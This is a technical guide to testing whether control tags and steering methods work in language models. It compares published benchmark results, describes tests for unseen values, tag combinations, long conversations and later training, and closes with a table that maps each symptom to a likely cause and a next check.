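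The same caution applies to the other side of a comparison. AxBench originally ranked sparse autoencoders far below fine-tuning, but in *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used autoencoders to come close to the fine-tuning result after choosing and labelling the features more carefully.

Published comparisons of instructions with trained controls have had mixed results. On AxBench, written instructions had the highest average score, 0.89 out of 2, compared with 0.74 for the best fine-tuning method. The two scored almost the same on the 2-billion-parameter model, and instructions scored clearly higher on the 9-billion-parameter one. But Wu and colleagues fine-tuned separately for each concept, on just 72 examples that expressed it, so AxBench did not test tags.

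Castillo and colleagues provide a closer comparison, with one base model and concepts set in the prompt:

| Pythia-2.8B | Concept score, out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Plain instruction, no training on steered replies | 0.45 |
| Separate fine-tuning for each concept | 0.89 |
| Trained on steered replies, concept given as tags | 1.13 |
| Trained on steered replies, concept given as an instruction | 1.61 |

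Training had a large effect here. Once the model had trained on either instructions or tags, instructions worked better, although the mismatch between training and test tags may explain part of that gap. The stronger chat models scored about 1.2 with a plain instruction and none of this training, so a developer who starts from one has less to gain from the training.

Combining written instructions with steering tokens may work best. Radevski and colleagues tested combinations of three requests that they had not used to train their "and" vector. Llama 3 8B satisfied all three requests in 40.2% of cases with written instructions, 39.5% with steering tokens and 52.9% with both. A developer would have to test whether plain-text tags add as much as steering tokens did.

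The conflict test should run in both directions. In one example from *Who is In Charge?* (2025), the system prompt required French and the user asked for English, and the model wrote in French, as if the system prompt had priority. When *Who is In Charge?* reversed the languages, the model again began in French, which was now the user's choice, and only later drifted into English, so the first result alone would have been misleading. For a tag, the developer also has to decide in advance whether the tag or the user's words should take priority, because a tag that always overrides the user may be a fault.

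### Harder conditions

**Unseen values.** One test is to leave a few values out of training and check whether the model follows them. A model trained on lengths of 100 and 200 words might manage 150, but an arbitrary new code such as "style 7" should fail. Attributes with several levels of detail need a test at each level. In Xu and colleagues' experiments on Gemma 2 9B, written instructions scored about 3 out of 4 at every level, while scores for the best steering vectors fell from 2.94 for broad aims to 1.72 for specific wording.

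Testing on unfamiliar prompts also matters, because the attribute may persist while quality drops. Yang and colleagues trained adapters, small sets of extra parameters, in English and tested them in four other languages. In those languages, the adapters strengthened the concept about as much as in English (1.12 points versus 1.08), but they reduced relevance more (0.47 points versus 0.30).

Prompts from real use contain mostly common requests, so a test should also include rare combinations. Chang and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B had a median error of 0.40 when asked to make a text harder and more formal, or easier and less formal, and 0.54 when the two changes went in opposite directions.

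They later used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, and the gap in side effects between these two kinds of request fell from 0.114 to 0.005. The gap closed because side effects on the easier requests rose from 0.216 to 0.322, while those on the opposite-direction requests barely fell, from 0.330 to 0.317. Because a gap can shrink this way, a developer should report the matched and mismatched rates as well as the difference between them.

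A test of several tags at once should report how often each tag works and how often all of them do. If three tags each work 90% of the time and their failures are independent, all three should work in about 73% of answers. A much lower figure suggests that the tags interfere with each other. The test should also try the tags in different orders. Some combinations are hard for reasons unrelated to the tags. For example, Radevski and colleagues point out that title case conflicts with German, which capitalises all nouns.

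These benchmarks give little guidance on long conversations, because Wu and colleagues generated at most 128 tokens per answer and Chang and colleagues tested single requests. A simple test sets the tag once, uses the same scripted user messages for every tag value, and measures the attribute after 1, 5 and 20 turns. A second run puts the tag in every message, and a third changes the tag halfway through. If the old style continues after the change, the earlier answers probably influence the model more than the new tag does.

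Later training can weaken a tag's effect, so the whole test should be repeated after each stage with the same prompts and settings. For example, reinforcement learning weakened Qwen3's direct mode while its accuracy rose. An ordinary benchmark would have shown only the improvement.

### From symptom to next check

Whatever the symptom, the first step is to print the exact text the model receives and compare it with a training example. A template may have dropped the tag, moved it or changed its wording.

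| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| No value differs from no tag | The tag added little to what the prompt already showed | Train a classifier to guess the tag from the prompt alone |
| A meaningless tag works as well as a real one | The model reacts to the presence of any tag | Compare with a model trained on shuffled tags |
| Matched tags work, mismatched tags fail | The model relies on the prompt | Add filtered counterfactual examples and test again |
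| One value works, another doesn't | Too few examples, or wrong labels | Count that value's examples and read 50 of them |
| The labeller reports far more success than people do | The model learned the labeller's errors | Read the answers on which they disagree |
| The tag works but quality falls | The tag also marks another attribute, such as length | Measure other attributes under each value |
| The model writes the right tag before its answer, but the answer doesn't match | The answers in training often didn't fit their tags | Relabel a sample of training answers by hand |
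| Tags work alone but not together | Rare or incompatible combinations | Count the combinations in training and try other orders |
| The effect fades during a conversation | Earlier text outweighs the tag | Repeat the tag in each message |
| The effect weakens after more training | The new data had only one tag value, or the reward ignored the tag | Test saved versions of the model from each stage |
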